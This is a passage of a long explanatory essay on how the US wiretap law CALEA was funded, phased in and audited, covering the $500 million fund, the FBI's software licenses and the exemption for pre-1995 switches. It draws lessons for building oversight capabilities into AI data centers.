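# Cost reimbursement and phased deadlines in implementing CALEA, and what they suggest for AI data centers

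## What CALEA required and what Congress promised in 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which President Clinton signed on October 25, 1994, is a United States federal law that requires telephone companies to build networks that let them carry out lawful wiretaps. The Act did not widen anyone's legal power to listen in on calls, and police still needed a court order for each tap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the telephone industry, privacy groups and law enforcement all agree that Congress intended no expansion of that power. The new duty was to prepare the network before any order arrived, whether or not one ever did. In exchange, Congress authorized $500 million for modifying equipment already in service, but left most of the cost of newer equipment with the companies.

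CALEA applies to carriers, meaning companies that transmit or switch communications for the public. In 1994 these were mainly local telephone companies and cellular operators.

### Why digital switching worried the FBI

A switch is the machine in a telephone exchange that connects one line to another. Older switches did this with electrical contacts, and calls began and ended on copper wires. Tapping such a line was cheap. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how an investigator attached a listening device to the circuit that belonged to a given telephone number. Because AT&T set the standards for the national system, the equipment behaved predictably everywhere.

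That uniformity ended in 1984, when an antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its regional companies and each carrier began to buy new technology on its own schedule. Meanwhile, computers were replacing the contact switches. Computerized switches let subscribers forward calls to another number. A forwarded call never travels down the wire to the original telephone, so a device clipped to that wire misses it. A cellular caller has no fixed wire and may move from one company's system to another's during a call. The practical place to intercept such calls is inside the switch, in software that the carrier and the manufacturer control.

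Existing law did not clearly cover that software. In 1970, a federal appeals court sided with a telephone company that had refused to help the FBI with a wiretap, and Congress responded by requiring companies to assist and entitling them to compensation for reasonable expenses. But no court had decided whether a company must design its system so that a tap is possible. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the main congressional report on the CALEA bill, treats this as the gap to close.

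The FBI's evidence came from a survey of police agencies. Director Louis Freeh told a joint House and Senate hearing in March 1994 that the Bureau had found 91 cases in which technology had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. Doubts persisted, so the Bureau surveyed agencies again and presented 183 cases in April. The largest group, 54 cases or about three in ten, involved cellular systems with too few ports to run all the taps that agencies wanted at once. Another 33 involved a failure to capture dialed digits at the same time as the audio, 20 involved speed dialing, voice dialing or call waiting, and 10 involved call forwarding. The label "digital telephony" therefore described the debate only loosely, and the committee acknowledged that the issues went far beyond the change from analog to digital transmission.

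Outsiders could not check the count, because the FBI gave Congress the details on condition that they stay private. Farber (1994), in *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing*, circulated an account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group that testified on the bill. In that account, Freeh concedes under questioning that many of the 183 cases involved pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialed but not the conversation. The count may also have understated the problem, because officers had often not requested orders that they knew a carrier could not carry out, according to Hazel Edwards of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Roy Neel, president of the United States Telephone Association, doubted that any bill was necessary, but when Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether much of the ability to wiretap would soon be lost, Neel answered that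 for a number of new services this was "probably true".

### The four capabilities and who had to deliver them

Section 103 of the Act lists the capability requirements, the functions that a carrier's network must be able to perform for an authorized wiretap:

1. The carrier can promptly isolate a target's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them.
2. The carrier can promptly isolate call-identifying information, chiefly the numbers a call comes from and goes to, where that information is reasonably available to it.
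3. The carrier can hand both over in a form that the agency can transmit to a location away from the carrier's premises.
4. The carrier can do all this without the target noticing and while protecting the privacy of communications that the order does not cover.

These requirements describe outcomes, and Congress deliberately did not specify how carriers should achieve them. No agency could demand a specific design or block a new service. The House Judiciary Committee called the requirements "both a floor and a ceiling" and urged a narrow reading of them. Carriers had to decrypt a customer's messages only if they had supplied the encryption and had the means to undo it. The committee also exempted "information services", which included internet service providers and online services such as America Online.

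Capacity, the number of wiretaps a carrier must be able to run at once, was a separate and separately funded obligation. The Attorney General had to publish estimates of how many wiretaps agencies would need and where. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* section, a court may not order a carrier to provide more capacity than the Attorney General has agreed to pay for.

The duty fell on carriers, but they depended on the companies that made their switches. The committee's bill therefore required manufacturers to supply the necessary features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge", and the committee expected enforcement to come mostly through ordinary purchase contracts. Industry standards bodies were to turn the four capabilities into technical specifications. A carrier that met a published standard counted as compliant, an arrangement known as a safe harbor.

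The Act gave the central role to the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. The Attorney General delegated responsibilities under CALEA to the FBI Director, as the Bureau explained when it published its cost rules in the Federal Register (1997). The FBI, which wanted the wiretaps, therefore also negotiated how much to pay for them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, could grant extra time, rule on whether compliance was reasonable for newer equipment, and replace an industry standard it found deficient. The Justice Department's Inspector General had to audit progress every two years, and *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) is one of those audits. The committee's bill let courts fine a carrier or manufacturer up to $10,000 for each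 day it violated an enforcement order.

### The bargain in dates and provisions

Three dates fixed who paid and by when:

- **October 25, 1994.** CALEA became law, and a four-year clock started.
- **January 1, 1995.** This was the cost cutoff. The government could pay to modify equipment in place by this date, while carriers would generally pay for anything they installed later. The committee's bill had drawn the line at enactment, about ten weeks earlier.
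- **October 25, 1998.** Carriers had to have the four capabilities in place, under a deadline that the FCC later moved repeatedly.

CALEA gave companies four years to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, FBI officials expected the industry and law enforcement to agree on a standard within a year, and telecommunications consultants thought companies would need another three years to design, build and deploy equipment that met it. Any dispute over the standard would therefore push the work past the deadline.

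Five provisions carried the financial and timing terms:

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Section 107(c) | Lets the FCC grant extensions of up to two years when available technology does not permit compliance in time. |
| Section 109(a) | Lets the Attorney General agree to pay all reasonable costs of modifying equipment in place by January 1, 1995. |
| Section 109(b) | Has the FCC decide, on petition, whether compliance is "reasonably achievable" for later equipment; if it is not, the Attorney General may pay the extra cost, and otherwise the carrier counts as compliant. |
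| Section 109(d) | Treats the older equipment as compliant if a carrier has asked for payment and the Attorney General has not agreed, until the carrier replaces or substantially upgrades it. |
| Section 110 | Authorizes $500 million in total for fiscal years 1995 through 1998, available until spent. |

In explaining its bill, the House Judiciary Committee wrote that the government would be required to pay all reasonable retrofit costs. But under section 109(a), the Attorney General only "may, subject to the availability of appropriations, agree to pay" them. Section 110 authorizes funding, which permits Congress to provide money later but does not provide any. The committee's version also authorized "such sums as are necessary" for every year after 1997, but the enacted law in the U.S. Code has no such clause, so the authorization ends at $500 million.

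The law therefore guaranteed that carriers would not have to pay to modify their old equipment. If the money fell short, they could leave that equipment unchanged and still comply. The FBI bore the risk of a shortfall, since any old switch it could not afford to modify might lack the new capability for as long as the carrier kept it in service.

### What the capability was expected to cost

The FBI maintained that $500 million would cover all the upgrades. Freeh gave a lower figure of $300 million on *Meet the Press*, according to Dispatch (1994), a newsletter openly hostile to the bill. McCandlish (1994) reported for the EFF, in *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal*, that the industry countered that costs would be five to ten times the authorized sum. That implies $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Neel told the March hearing that revising call forwarding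 alone would cost about $1.8 billion.

Both sides had reasons to skew their cost estimates. Freeh called passage that year a "drop-dead issue", and a low estimate made passage easier. Carriers wanted to be required to comply only to the extent that the government paid, so a high estimate helped their case.

GAO's auditors had less at stake, and they declined to give a single number. In testimony on August 11, 1994, Hazel Edwards (1994), in *Electronic Surveillance*, put the total cost at anywhere from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. She reported industry estimates of $15,000 to about $100,000 to upgrade one switch, with roughly 20,000 switches on the landline network. That implies a total of $300 million to about $2 billion, before counting cellular systems. The authorized $500 million works out to $25,000 per landline switch, so it would have covered all of them only if nearly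 every upgrade had cost close to the low end of the range.

Her explanation for the width of that range is more useful than the range itself. The capability requirements were reasonably well defined by mid-1994, but Congress was setting a budget before the industry had worked out how to meet them, and different approaches could differ greatly in price. The capacity requirement was vaguer. If agencies asked for more simultaneous taps than existing switches could handle, carriers would have to redesign or replace some of those switches, and nobody could say how many.

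The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost the government, did not test whether the $500 million would be enough. Its estimate, printed in the House report, shows federal spending of $25 million in 1995, $100 million in 1996 and $375 million in 1997, then about $100 million a year. The first three years add up to the $500 million the bill authorized because CBO assumed that Congress would appropriate all of it and estimated only how fast the government would spend it. CBO called even the later figures "very uncertain" because the technical solutions were unknown.

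Questions about the $500 million continued after enactment. Washington Technology's *Costs May Foil Wiretap Bill* (1995) quotes an FBI spokesman who, when asked about the figure that spring, said "we don't know". James Curlin, who was leading the Office of Technology Assessment's study of the law, said in the same article that nobody really knew.

### Why Congress split the bill by date

The argument for treating new equipment differently was about cost. Representatives Don Edwards and Rick Boucher, in additional views attached to the House Judiciary Committee report, wrote that designing wiretap access into new equipment was "obviously much more economical" than retrofitting it. The FBI went further and predicted that future costs would be minimal, because manufacturers would deal with them at the design stage and spread them across the whole industry. Hazel Edwards of GAO similarly recommended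 telling standards bodies early in product development what law enforcement needed, and timing upgrades to coincide with replacements that carriers already planned.

Old equipment offered no such savings, because carriers would have to modify systems they had bought and installed under earlier rules. The committee presented federal payment for that work as a way to ease the burden on them. It also cited accountability. If the money had to pass through the normal appropriations process, and the Attorney General had to report each year on who received it, Congress and the public could see what the surveillance capability cost.

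Industry witnesses accepted the logic for old equipment but disputed it for new equipment. McCandlish recounts that they argued no one could price compliance for technologies that had not yet been designed, and that high costs would slow the introduction of new services. Jerry Berman, the EFF's policy director, objected on privacy grounds, arguing that companies that had to pay for compliance themselves might choose cheap methods that weakened their networks' security. He had also warned at the August hearing that a mandate without matching reimbursement would spread unnecessary surveillance capability around the country, since agencies would have little reason to limit their requests.

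The disagreement was about whether designing in the capability would really be cheap. If it was, charging carriers did little harm and saved the Treasury an open-ended commitment. If it was expensive, the date in the statute would shift a large public cost onto telephone companies and their customers. The economic argument was only that building early costs less than retrofitting, which does not establish how much it costs or who ought to pay.

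Don Edwards and Boucher acknowledged that the costs for new switches might be "de minimis or they may be substantial", and they proposed that the FCC decide case by case how to divide them. They wanted the FCC to guard against "goldplating", whether by agencies requesting upgrades they did not need or by companies billing the government for modernizing their own networks. They also asked it to weigh privacy, competition and telephone rates. Section 109(b), which lists eleven factors for the FCC to consider, follows much of that plan but starts from the presumption that the carrier pays.

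### The parallel with computing for AI

Similar choices would arise if a government wanted to supervise the data centers behind artificial intelligence. A compute provider is a company that owns or rents out the data-center computing power used to train or run AI models. An oversight capability is a function built into chips, data centers or cloud services, such as a tamper-resistant log of very large training runs, that lets an authorized body learn or check how someone is using that computing power. CALEA itself requires no such capability. The committee's bill exempted "information services," including any offering of a capability for storing, transforming or processing information via telecommunications, which covers much of what cloud companies sell. But Congress faced a similar problem when it ordered private companies to build a capability ahead of any particular request to use it,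 on networks full of equipment designed without it, before anyone had written the technical standard or knew the price. A legislature that ordered oversight capabilities for AI would also have to decide whether to pay for changes to machines already running, who should bear the cost in new ones, and how many years to allow. More than a decade of audits and FCC orders document how those decisions worked out for CALEA.

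## How the $500 million was raised and spent

Congress authorized the $500 million for fiscal years 1995 through 1998 but provided none of it until September 30, 1996, 23 months after CALEA became law and almost halfway through the 48 months that carriers had to comply. That day, in a large spending act, Congress created the Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund, the Treasury account for CALEA payments, and put in a first $60 million.

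Money in the fund did not expire at the end of a fiscal year, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies could transfer their unspent balances into it. The Attorney General could use the fund to pay equipment manufacturers as well as carriers, and about 90 percent of the money went on software from manufacturers.

### When the money arrived

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General listed the deposits in its 2006 audit:

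| Fiscal year | Source | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Direct appropriation | $60,000,000 | $60,000,000 |
| 1997 | Justice Department Working Capital Fund | $40,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| 1997 | Postal Inspection Service | $1,000,000 | $101,000,000 |
| 1997 | Customs Service | $1,580,270 | $102,580,270 |
| 2000 | Direct appropriation | $15,000,000 | $117,580,270 |
| 2000 | Supplemental appropriation | $181,000,000 | $298,580,270 |
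| 2001 | Direct appropriation | $200,976,876 | $499,557,146 |

Congress and the agencies thus provided all but $443,000 of the $500 million authorized. But about $397 million, four-fifths of the total, came in fiscal 2000 and 2001. Fiscal 2000 began nearly a year after the original deadline of October 1998. In 1994, the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that the government would spend all $500 million by the end of fiscal 1997, but deposits had reached only $102.6 million by then.

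The late appropriations do not explain why carriers missed the 1998 deadline, since the FBI was not yet spending the money it had. In March 1998, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had paid carriers nothing and that carriers had modified no equipment. The FBI and the carriers still disagreed about which capabilities the law required, so there was no finished product to buy.

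The balance began to limit the FBI in February 1999, when the switch maker Nortel offered it a nationwide software license for $101.8 million. The license would use up all but about $800,000 of the deposits to date. Because federal law bars an agency from committing more money than Congress has appropriated, the FBI could not sign contracts of that size with other manufacturers until the fiscal 2000 money arrived.

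### The FBI's rules for claiming costs

The FBI's reimbursement rules took effect on April 21, 1997, two and a half years into the four-year compliance period. Under the FBI's *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1997), a carrier could not simply do the work and send a bill. The process had four steps:

1. The FBI chose equipment according to law enforcement priorities, such as how many wiretaps agencies had run in the area and how much working life the equipment had left. It then asked the carrier for a proposal.
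2. The carrier submitted an estimate that broke the cost down into materials, labor, subcontractors and other items, with a unit cost for each.
3. The FBI and the carrier negotiated a "cooperative agreement" that fixed the terms.
4. The carrier did the work and requested payment, matching its actual costs to the estimate. The FBI could audit its books.

A carrier could not recover money it spent before signing an agreement. The FBI also assured carriers that they did not have to spend anything on eligible equipment until they had signed one. It therefore made sense for carriers with old switches to wait for the FBI to contact them.

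Once a carrier had an agreement, it could claim the cost of installing, inspecting and testing a modification, training staff to use it, and directly supervising the work. It could not claim for lawyers, accountants, marketing or depreciation, or for extra costs caused by missing the agreed schedule. Eligibility depended on the work, not the job title. If the chief executive of a small company was also its network engineer, the company could claim for time spent fitting wiretap software into the network but not for time spent running the business.

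The reimbursement rules excluded profit. The FBI had considered using the government's ordinary procurement regulations, but those let contractors earn a profit, and CALEA covers only costs directly tied to compliance. The rules also excluded general overhead, so a carrier could still lose a little money even if its claim was fully approved.

For dual-use changes, which also serve some purpose other than wiretapping, CALEA lets the government pay only the incremental cost of making the change suitable for wiretaps. If a carrier spent $50,000 on a faster processor so that a switch could offer new services, and another $4,000 to adapt it for interception, the government could pay only the $4,000. Without this restriction, a carrier could have used the wiretap budget to modernize its network, which was one form of the "goldplating" that Representatives Edwards and Boucher had warned about.

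The principle is clear enough, but the FBI did not explain how to apply it. When carriers asked how it would decide whether a change had another use, the FBI replied that the question was outside the scope of an accounting rule. Carriers also asked how it would measure the increment, and the FBI replied that each carrier should propose a method in its own agreement. Carriers therefore could not predict how much of a planned upgrade the government would pay for.

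Carriers also had to prove that each cost was reasonable, meaning no more than a prudent business would incur in a competitive market. Several objected, but the FBI kept the provision because it is standard in federal contracting. Small carriers complained that the rules made them responsible for the cost data of suppliers that had no competitors, and that they had little leverage over such suppliers. The FBI promised to make accommodations but kept the requirement. Within two years, the FBI itself tried to get cost data from switch manufacturers and failed.

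### Who paid for capacity

Payment for capacity, the number of wiretaps a system could handle at once, followed a separate procedure. The FBI published its final capacity requirements on March 12, 1998. Each carrier then had 180 days to file a statement listing the systems that fell short. The FBI could agree to pay for expanding them, and until it agreed, the carrier counted as compliant.

The United States Telecom Association, which represented about 1,400 telephone companies, sued over capacity that carriers would add later. When a carrier enlarges a switch for its customers, it also adds capacity for more wiretaps, and the association wanted the government to pay for its share of that capacity. The FBI maintained that it owed money only for shortfalls that a carrier had listed in its statement and that the FBI had agreed to fix.

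The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit sided with the FBI on this point in January 2002. Writing for the court in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Williams (2002) reasoned that CALEA pays only for "modifications", and that a carrier can modify only systems that exist when it files its statement. For other systems, the government "helps itself to capacity that is available".

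The association had argued that this reading would distort investment. A carrier that expected no payment for spare capacity would build only what its customers needed, then wait for the FBI's next notice and have the government pay to enlarge the system. That would bring back the expensive retrofitting that Congress had hoped to avoid. The court did not dispute this economic argument, but it found the text of the law clear enough to settle the matter. It left undecided the association's claim that judges should not defer to the FBI's interpretation because the Bureau had a financial interest in the outcome.

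The FBI lost on the three other issues, which concerned how it had defined the capacity it wanted:

- **Time to expand.** The FBI gave carriers five business days to grow from their initial capacity to the maximum. It had taken that figure from the time needed to set up a single wiretap. Ordering, installing and testing new hardware takes longer, and the court struck the requirement down.
- **Type of wiretap.** The FBI's numbers treated all interceptions alike. Recording a conversation can require up to five delivery channels, while a device that only logs dialed numbers usually needs one.
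- **Simultaneous use.** The FBI counted interceptions as simultaneous if they took place on the same day, even if they never overlapped.

The court sent the last two definitions back for a better explanation but left them in force in the meantime.

The dispute had little effect on the fund. As late as 2004, the FBI had not estimated the cost of capacity because there were too many possible technical solutions. It hoped that new technology would lower it. The fund's final accounts have no separate line for capacity.

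### What manufacturers expected to charge in 1999

Better cost figures for the four required capabilities became available in 1999, when the FCC was deciding which features carriers had to provide. The industry had published a technical standard, called J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI wanted nine further features, known as the punch list. One of them, for example, would capture digits that a target dials after a call has connected to a second carrier. Five manufacturers told the FCC how much revenue they expected from selling the necessary software and some hardware. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) gives combined totals, which group as follows:

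| Expected revenue, $ millions (rounded) | Wireless | Landline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standard | 348 | 569 | 916 |
| Six punch-list features the FCC required | 187 | 147 | 334 |
| Three punch-list features the FCC rejected | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| All | 582 | 749 | 1,330 |

The standard and the six required features together come to $1.25 billion. The $500 million Congress had authorized would have covered 40 percent of that, or a little over half the cost of the industry standard alone. The most expensive feature on the punch list was capturing later digits, at $121 million.

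These totals covered five manufacturers but not Ericsson, which claimed to have installed nearly 30 percent of all wireless switches, Gregson (1999) reported in *COST DATA PROVES CALEA PUNCH LIST IS TOO EXPENSIVE*. They also excluded the carriers' own engineering and installation work. Of the large telephone companies, GTE put its landline cost of meeting the industry standard at more than $400 million, and SBC gave a figure of $326 million. Those two companies expected to spend more than $726 million together, while the manufacturers expected $569 million in landline revenue from the entire country.

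The FBI and the Justice Department argued that the totals were too high. They said the manufacturers had used list prices, from which carriers commonly received discounts of as much as 65 percent. They also suspected that some figures included capacity, or software for remote switches that did not need it. The telephone association replied that there was no evidence of such discounts. Gregson noted that some manufacturers had included revenue from a government purchase of licenses while others had not, so the five sets of figures were not fully comparable.

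The FCC accepted the totals as "a reasonable guide" but acknowledged that they did not represent all of the carriers' costs. That seems fair for the software. The carriers' much larger numbers deserve more caution because they came from companies trying to persuade the FCC to require less.

### Why the FBI bought licenses from manufacturers

The cost rules were designed for paying carriers one at a time. But software would be one of the carriers' largest expenses, and hundreds of them would be buying the same product from a few companies, so the FBI decided to buy it for all of them. Attorney General Janet Reno told a congressional panel that the Justice Department had signed a letter of intent with a major manufacturer, according to RCR Wireless' *DOJ TO PROVIDE CALEA-COMPLIANT SOLUTION*.

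Under these deals the FBI paid for a right-to-use license, which let carriers with a given manufacturer's switches install that manufacturer's wiretap software without charge. The FBI expected a volume discount. Its general counsel said the arrangement also reduced the risk that manufacturers would make large profits from carriers, which would then pass the bill to the government. The FBI also had to negotiate with only five companies instead of more than a thousand.

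The government disclosed some of the prices. RCR Wireless reported the amounts for Lucent and for Siemens's landline switch, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recorded the two Motorola agreements of March 2001:

| Manufacturer | What the license covered | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 5ESS switch | $110 million |
| Nortel | Specified Nortel equipment at all US carriers | $101.8 million |
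| Motorola | Certain Motorola equipment | $30 million |
| Motorola | Nextel and certain other carriers | $25 million |
| Siemens | DCO landline switch | $20 million |
| Siemens, Lucent and Nortel | Dial-out software | $19.8 million, $19.6 million and $10.7 million |

A fifth manufacturer, AG Communications, took part. In all, the FBI spent about $400 million on the main licenses and about $50 million on dial-out software. This software sends intercepted calls to investigators over existing telephone lines, so carriers do not need to set up dedicated lines for each wiretap.

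The FBI used the money quickly once Congress provided it. By December 2001, the bureau had paid over $275 million and committed another $122 million, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2002).

The licenses also weakened the January 1, 1995 cutoff for reimbursement. Carriers could install the licensed software on switches of any age, so the government ended up covering a large part of the compliance costs for newer switches too.

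### Why nobody could judge the price

Manufacturers first asked for $734 million for the licenses and settled for about $447 million, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). The FBI bargained the price down by 39 percent, but that does not mean it got a good price, because a seller can set its opening bid as high as it likes. The FBI itself argued to the FCC that carriers got up to 65 percent off list prices. If so, 39 percent off was not obviously a bargain for a customer buying for the whole country.

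The FBI could not properly judge the price because it had neither the manufacturers' costs nor a competing offer. For each kind of switch, it was negotiating with the company that had built it, and the manufacturers repeatedly declined to provide adequate cost data. The cost rules let the FBI inspect carriers' books but not manufacturers'.

The problem appeared in the first deal, with Nortel. The Bureau's contract auditors reviewed the company's final offer in March 1999 and reported that they could not determine whether it was reasonable, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote in 2000. The offer combined the software licenses with activation, testing and extended support, which made the price of the software even harder to isolate.

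The FBI went ahead based on internal documents titled "Determination and Findings", which explained why it considered a purchase reasonable. One argument was that the software would save law enforcement agencies money in the long run. That may have been a good reason to buy it, but it would have been just as true at many other prices.

CALEA requires the Inspector General to report to Congress on whether the payments were reasonable and cost effective. In repeated audits through 2008, the auditors gave no opinion on the license costs because they lacked the data to form one. The House Judiciary Committee had argued in 1994 that public funding would let Congress and the public see what the surveillance capability cost. They could eventually see the total, but not how it compared with the cost of producing the software.

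### From a license to a working wiretap

A license entitled a carrier to use the software but did not put it into operation. The FBI's lawyers acknowledged this on September 1, 2000, when they wrote that signing the agreements "does not guarantee that CALEA-compliant solutions will be operable". The carrier still had to install the software on each switch, turn it on (a step called activation), adapt its security systems, train its staff and test the result. All of this cost money, and by the end of 2001 the FBI had already paid or committed about four-fifths of the fund for licenses.

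The FBI found the carriers' first estimates for this work exorbitant. Proposals from GTE, SBC and Verizon totaled more than the entire $500 million, even though SBC and Verizon submitted theirs after the FBI had paid for the software. At the end of 2003, the FBI had still not signed a general deployment agreement with any carrier.

The one exception was an agreement with Qwest, made after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to prepare 29 switches around Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Olympics. Qwest received $6.2 million, almost all of it from other FBI money, including a counterterrorism fund. That is about $214,000 per switch, though the agreement also covered a plan for carrying intercepted material to law enforcement agencies.

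The FBI then turned to the large regional telephone companies, which operated over half the country's landline switches, and opened talks with Verizon, BellSouth, Qwest and SBC. Verizon began with an estimate for its whole landline network, and the FBI rejected some items as costs that CALEA did not cover. In October 2004 the FBI's auditors found that even the reduced proposal appeared overstated. They recommended paying only for training, security changes, testing and the direct cost of deploying the software on three of Verizon's main types of switch. The FBI divided the approved total by the number of switches to set a fixed price per switch. It offered BellSouth similar terms without another long negotiation, and the agreements with both companies took effect in November 2005.

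The Inspector General's 2006 audit gives the planned number of switches without naming the carriers. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) names the carriers and gives the exact payments, but with the number of switches blacked out. The dollar amounts match, so it is possible to combine the two:

| Carrier | Payment | Switches | Cost per switch |
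|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | $2,901,900 | 1,158 | about $2,510 |
| BellSouth | $1,607,210 | 667 | about $2,410 |
| Both | $4,509,110 | 1,825 | about $2,470 |

The auditors' own average for Verizon was slightly higher, at $2,530.

Talks with one of the other two companies stalled because it had so much staff turnover. The other company first proposed $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified. At the rate Verizon accepted, that would activate almost 68,000 switches, but the entire country had fewer than 15,000 landline switches, according to FBI data from the 2004 audit. The company may have included equipment upgrades that the FBI had refused to pay for elsewhere, but those seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

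The FBI had also divided its money unevenly between the two agreements. Averaged over the 16,793 landline and wireless switches in the same data, the licenses cost about $27,000 per switch, roughly eleven times the price of activation. The FBI had bought licenses for the whole country, but in many places the software sat unused while carriers waited to be paid for activating it.

At $2,470 each, activating all 11,742 landline switches that dated from before the cutoff would have cost about $29 million, less than the roughly $45 million the FBI still had in early 2006. This calculation is rough, since smaller carriers would probably have paid more per switch and some switches would have needed other work first. The FBI's own estimate was much higher. In December 2003 it said it needed about $254 million to finish, $204 million more than it had. That estimate covered only the highest-priority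 switches, but it also included other projects, such as locating mobile phones, another dial-out license and payments for newer equipment. The Inspector General's auditors doubted that anyone could estimate the remaining cost precisely, but they agreed that the money left was very unlikely to be enough.

As the DOJ Office of the Inspector General explained in 2008, the auditors also could not determine whether the activation prices were reasonable, because the FBI had negotiated them without independent cost data or estimates from competing carriers. The FBI relied on the carriers' written certification that the software was active instead of testing the switches, and the auditors could only ask the carriers to confirm their own statements. When the auditors asked how often police used the activated switches, the carriers replied that they did not track wiretaps by switch.

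### How the fund ended

In late 2003 the FBI had almost $50 million that it had not committed to any contract, and it spent only a small part of that over the next four years. In 2006 the Inspector General advised the FBI to reconsider the benefits of activating landline switches before spending more, because almost 90 percent of wiretaps by then were on wireless systems. In 2007 Congress passed two laws that took back $40.3 million from the fund, which ended the FBI's plans for agreements with more landline carriers.

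According to the final accounts, the FBI spent $451.7 million on licenses and $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing, or about $60 on licenses for every dollar spent getting the software to work in carriers' networks. In December 2007 the fund held $5,037. The FBI and the Justice Department were arranging to move that sum to the department's Working Capital Fund, which had supplied $40 million of the original deposits, and to close the account. Any carrier still waiting for payment would need Congress to provide new money.

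## The exemption for equipment in place by January 1, 1995

CALEA grandfathered equipment in place by January 1, 1995, exempting it until the government paid to modify it, so carriers still waiting for payment when the compliance fund closed were not breaking the law. Whether a switch qualified, and for how long, depended on the phrases "installed or deployed" and "significantly upgraded". Congress had not defined either phrase, and the government and the industry argued over both for years.

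### How the exemption worked

Under sections 109(a) and 109(d), the status of a switch depends on four questions:

1. Did the carrier install or deploy the switch on or before January 1, 1995? If not, the carrier had to make it compliant by the deadline at its own expense, unless the FCC found that this was not reasonably achievable.
2. Had the carrier requested payment under the FBI's cost rules? Section 109(d) grants the exemption to carriers that had.
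3. Had the Attorney General agreed to pay all the reasonable costs of modifying the switch? If so, the carrier had to do the work. If not, the switch counted as compliant without it.
4. Had the carrier since replaced the switch, significantly upgraded it or otherwise made a major modification to it? If so, the exemption was over, and the switch fell under the rules for newer equipment.

The request for payment mattered less than this wording suggests. CALEA's enforcement section separately bars courts from ordering a carrier to modify old equipment unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay or the carrier has replaced or upgraded it. That protection does not depend on a request. Few carriers filed claims. In a review of its cost rules in the Federal Register (2008), the FBI counted 84 claims to date, many of them for installments on the software licenses. It estimated that CALEA covered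 more than 5,000 carriers, about 90 percent of them small businesses. Small carriers had filed three claims, for a total of $24,000.

The third question was how to read the word "all" in section 109(d). The FBI's licenses made wiretap software free for over 85 percent of pre-1995 equipment, but some carriers still had to pay to install it. On a literal reading, the exemption stayed in force until the government agreed to cover those costs too. On that reading, a carrier could leave the free software switched off and still comply.

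The exemption gave the FBI little leverage over a carrier that refused its terms. The FBI acknowledged in 1997 that if negotiations failed, the carrier would remain in compliance. It offered to consider mediation if the carrier agreed, and expected the two sides to share the cost. A carrier with an old switch could hold out for a better price without legal risk, which may help explain opening bids as high as $170 million.

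### When an upgrade ended the exemption

Half of the commenters on the FBI's cost rules asked the agency to define "significant upgrade." The FBI agreed that the term needed a definition but handled the question separately so that it could start paying carriers that had changed nothing since the cutoff.

The FBI considered an accounting test, under which an upgrade would be significant if it cost more than a set percentage of the equipment's value, but rejected it because an expensive change might have no effect on wiretapping. Tests based on technical features suited some kinds of equipment but not others. The FBI settled on what it called a public safety approach, which depended on whether a change had made authorized surveillance harder.

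The FBI published its first proposal in the Federal Register (1998) on April 28, 1998. Under the proposal, changes that carriers completed by October 25, 1998, the original compliance deadline, would end the exemption only if they both fundamentally altered the equipment or network and impeded surveillance. After that date, any change that impeded surveillance would end the exemption unless a statute required the change.

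Nearly every company and association that responded pointed out that a carrier could not add wiretap software during an upgrade if none existed. Some wanted the exemption to end only if a carrier had knowingly impeded surveillance. The Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association wanted "impede" to mean that investigators lost access to the content of a call, according to Gregson (1998), in *INDUSTRY URGES FBI TO CHANGE CALEA DEFINITIONS*. The FBI rejected this definition because garbled or intermittent delivery could ruin an investigation as thoroughly as a complete block.

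It did accept the point about missing software. Under a revised proposal in the Federal Register (2001), an upgrade would end the exemption only if it met three conditions:

- The carrier had activated, added or improved a feature in a way that hampered the delivery of intercepted calls or call-identifying information, and had not fixed the problem at its own expense within a reasonable time.
- Compliant technology was available when the carrier made the change, or should have been. The FBI would generally use December 31, 1999, because the FCC had found that manufacturers should be able to supply it by then.
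- No federal or state rule had required the change.

The FBI illustrated the definition with 15 examples. Enlarging a switch's capacity or fixing the year-2000 date problem would not count as a significant upgrade. Turning on a dormant call-forwarding feature or installing a general software upgrade could. In one example, police discovered a fault while starting a wiretap, and 24 hours was a reasonable time to fix it. In another, the carrier discovered the fault and had 72 hours.

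Even slight interference with wiretapping could count as "hampers," as the FBI noted. But a carrier could improve an old switch for years without losing the exemption, provided it repaired any resulting damage to wiretapping. The definition would have preserved whatever access investigators already had to that switch, but not necessarily added the four capabilities that CALEA required of newer equipment.

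The revised proposal also defined "replaced", a term the FBI had earlier thought too obvious to need a definition. Under the definition, a carrier replaced a switch when it substituted other equipment after compliant technology had become available, or should have become available. Repairs to a switch that stayed in the network did not count as replacement.

The FBI does not appear to have adopted either definition. In its 2008 Federal Register review, it described the 1997 rules as the ones in force and kept them unchanged. Carriers regularly updated the software on their switches, so many old switches had probably changed in ways that might have ended the exemption. Without a binding definition, carriers could not be certain that these switches were still exempt, and the FBI could not easily show that the exemption had ended.

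### The dispute over "installed or deployed"

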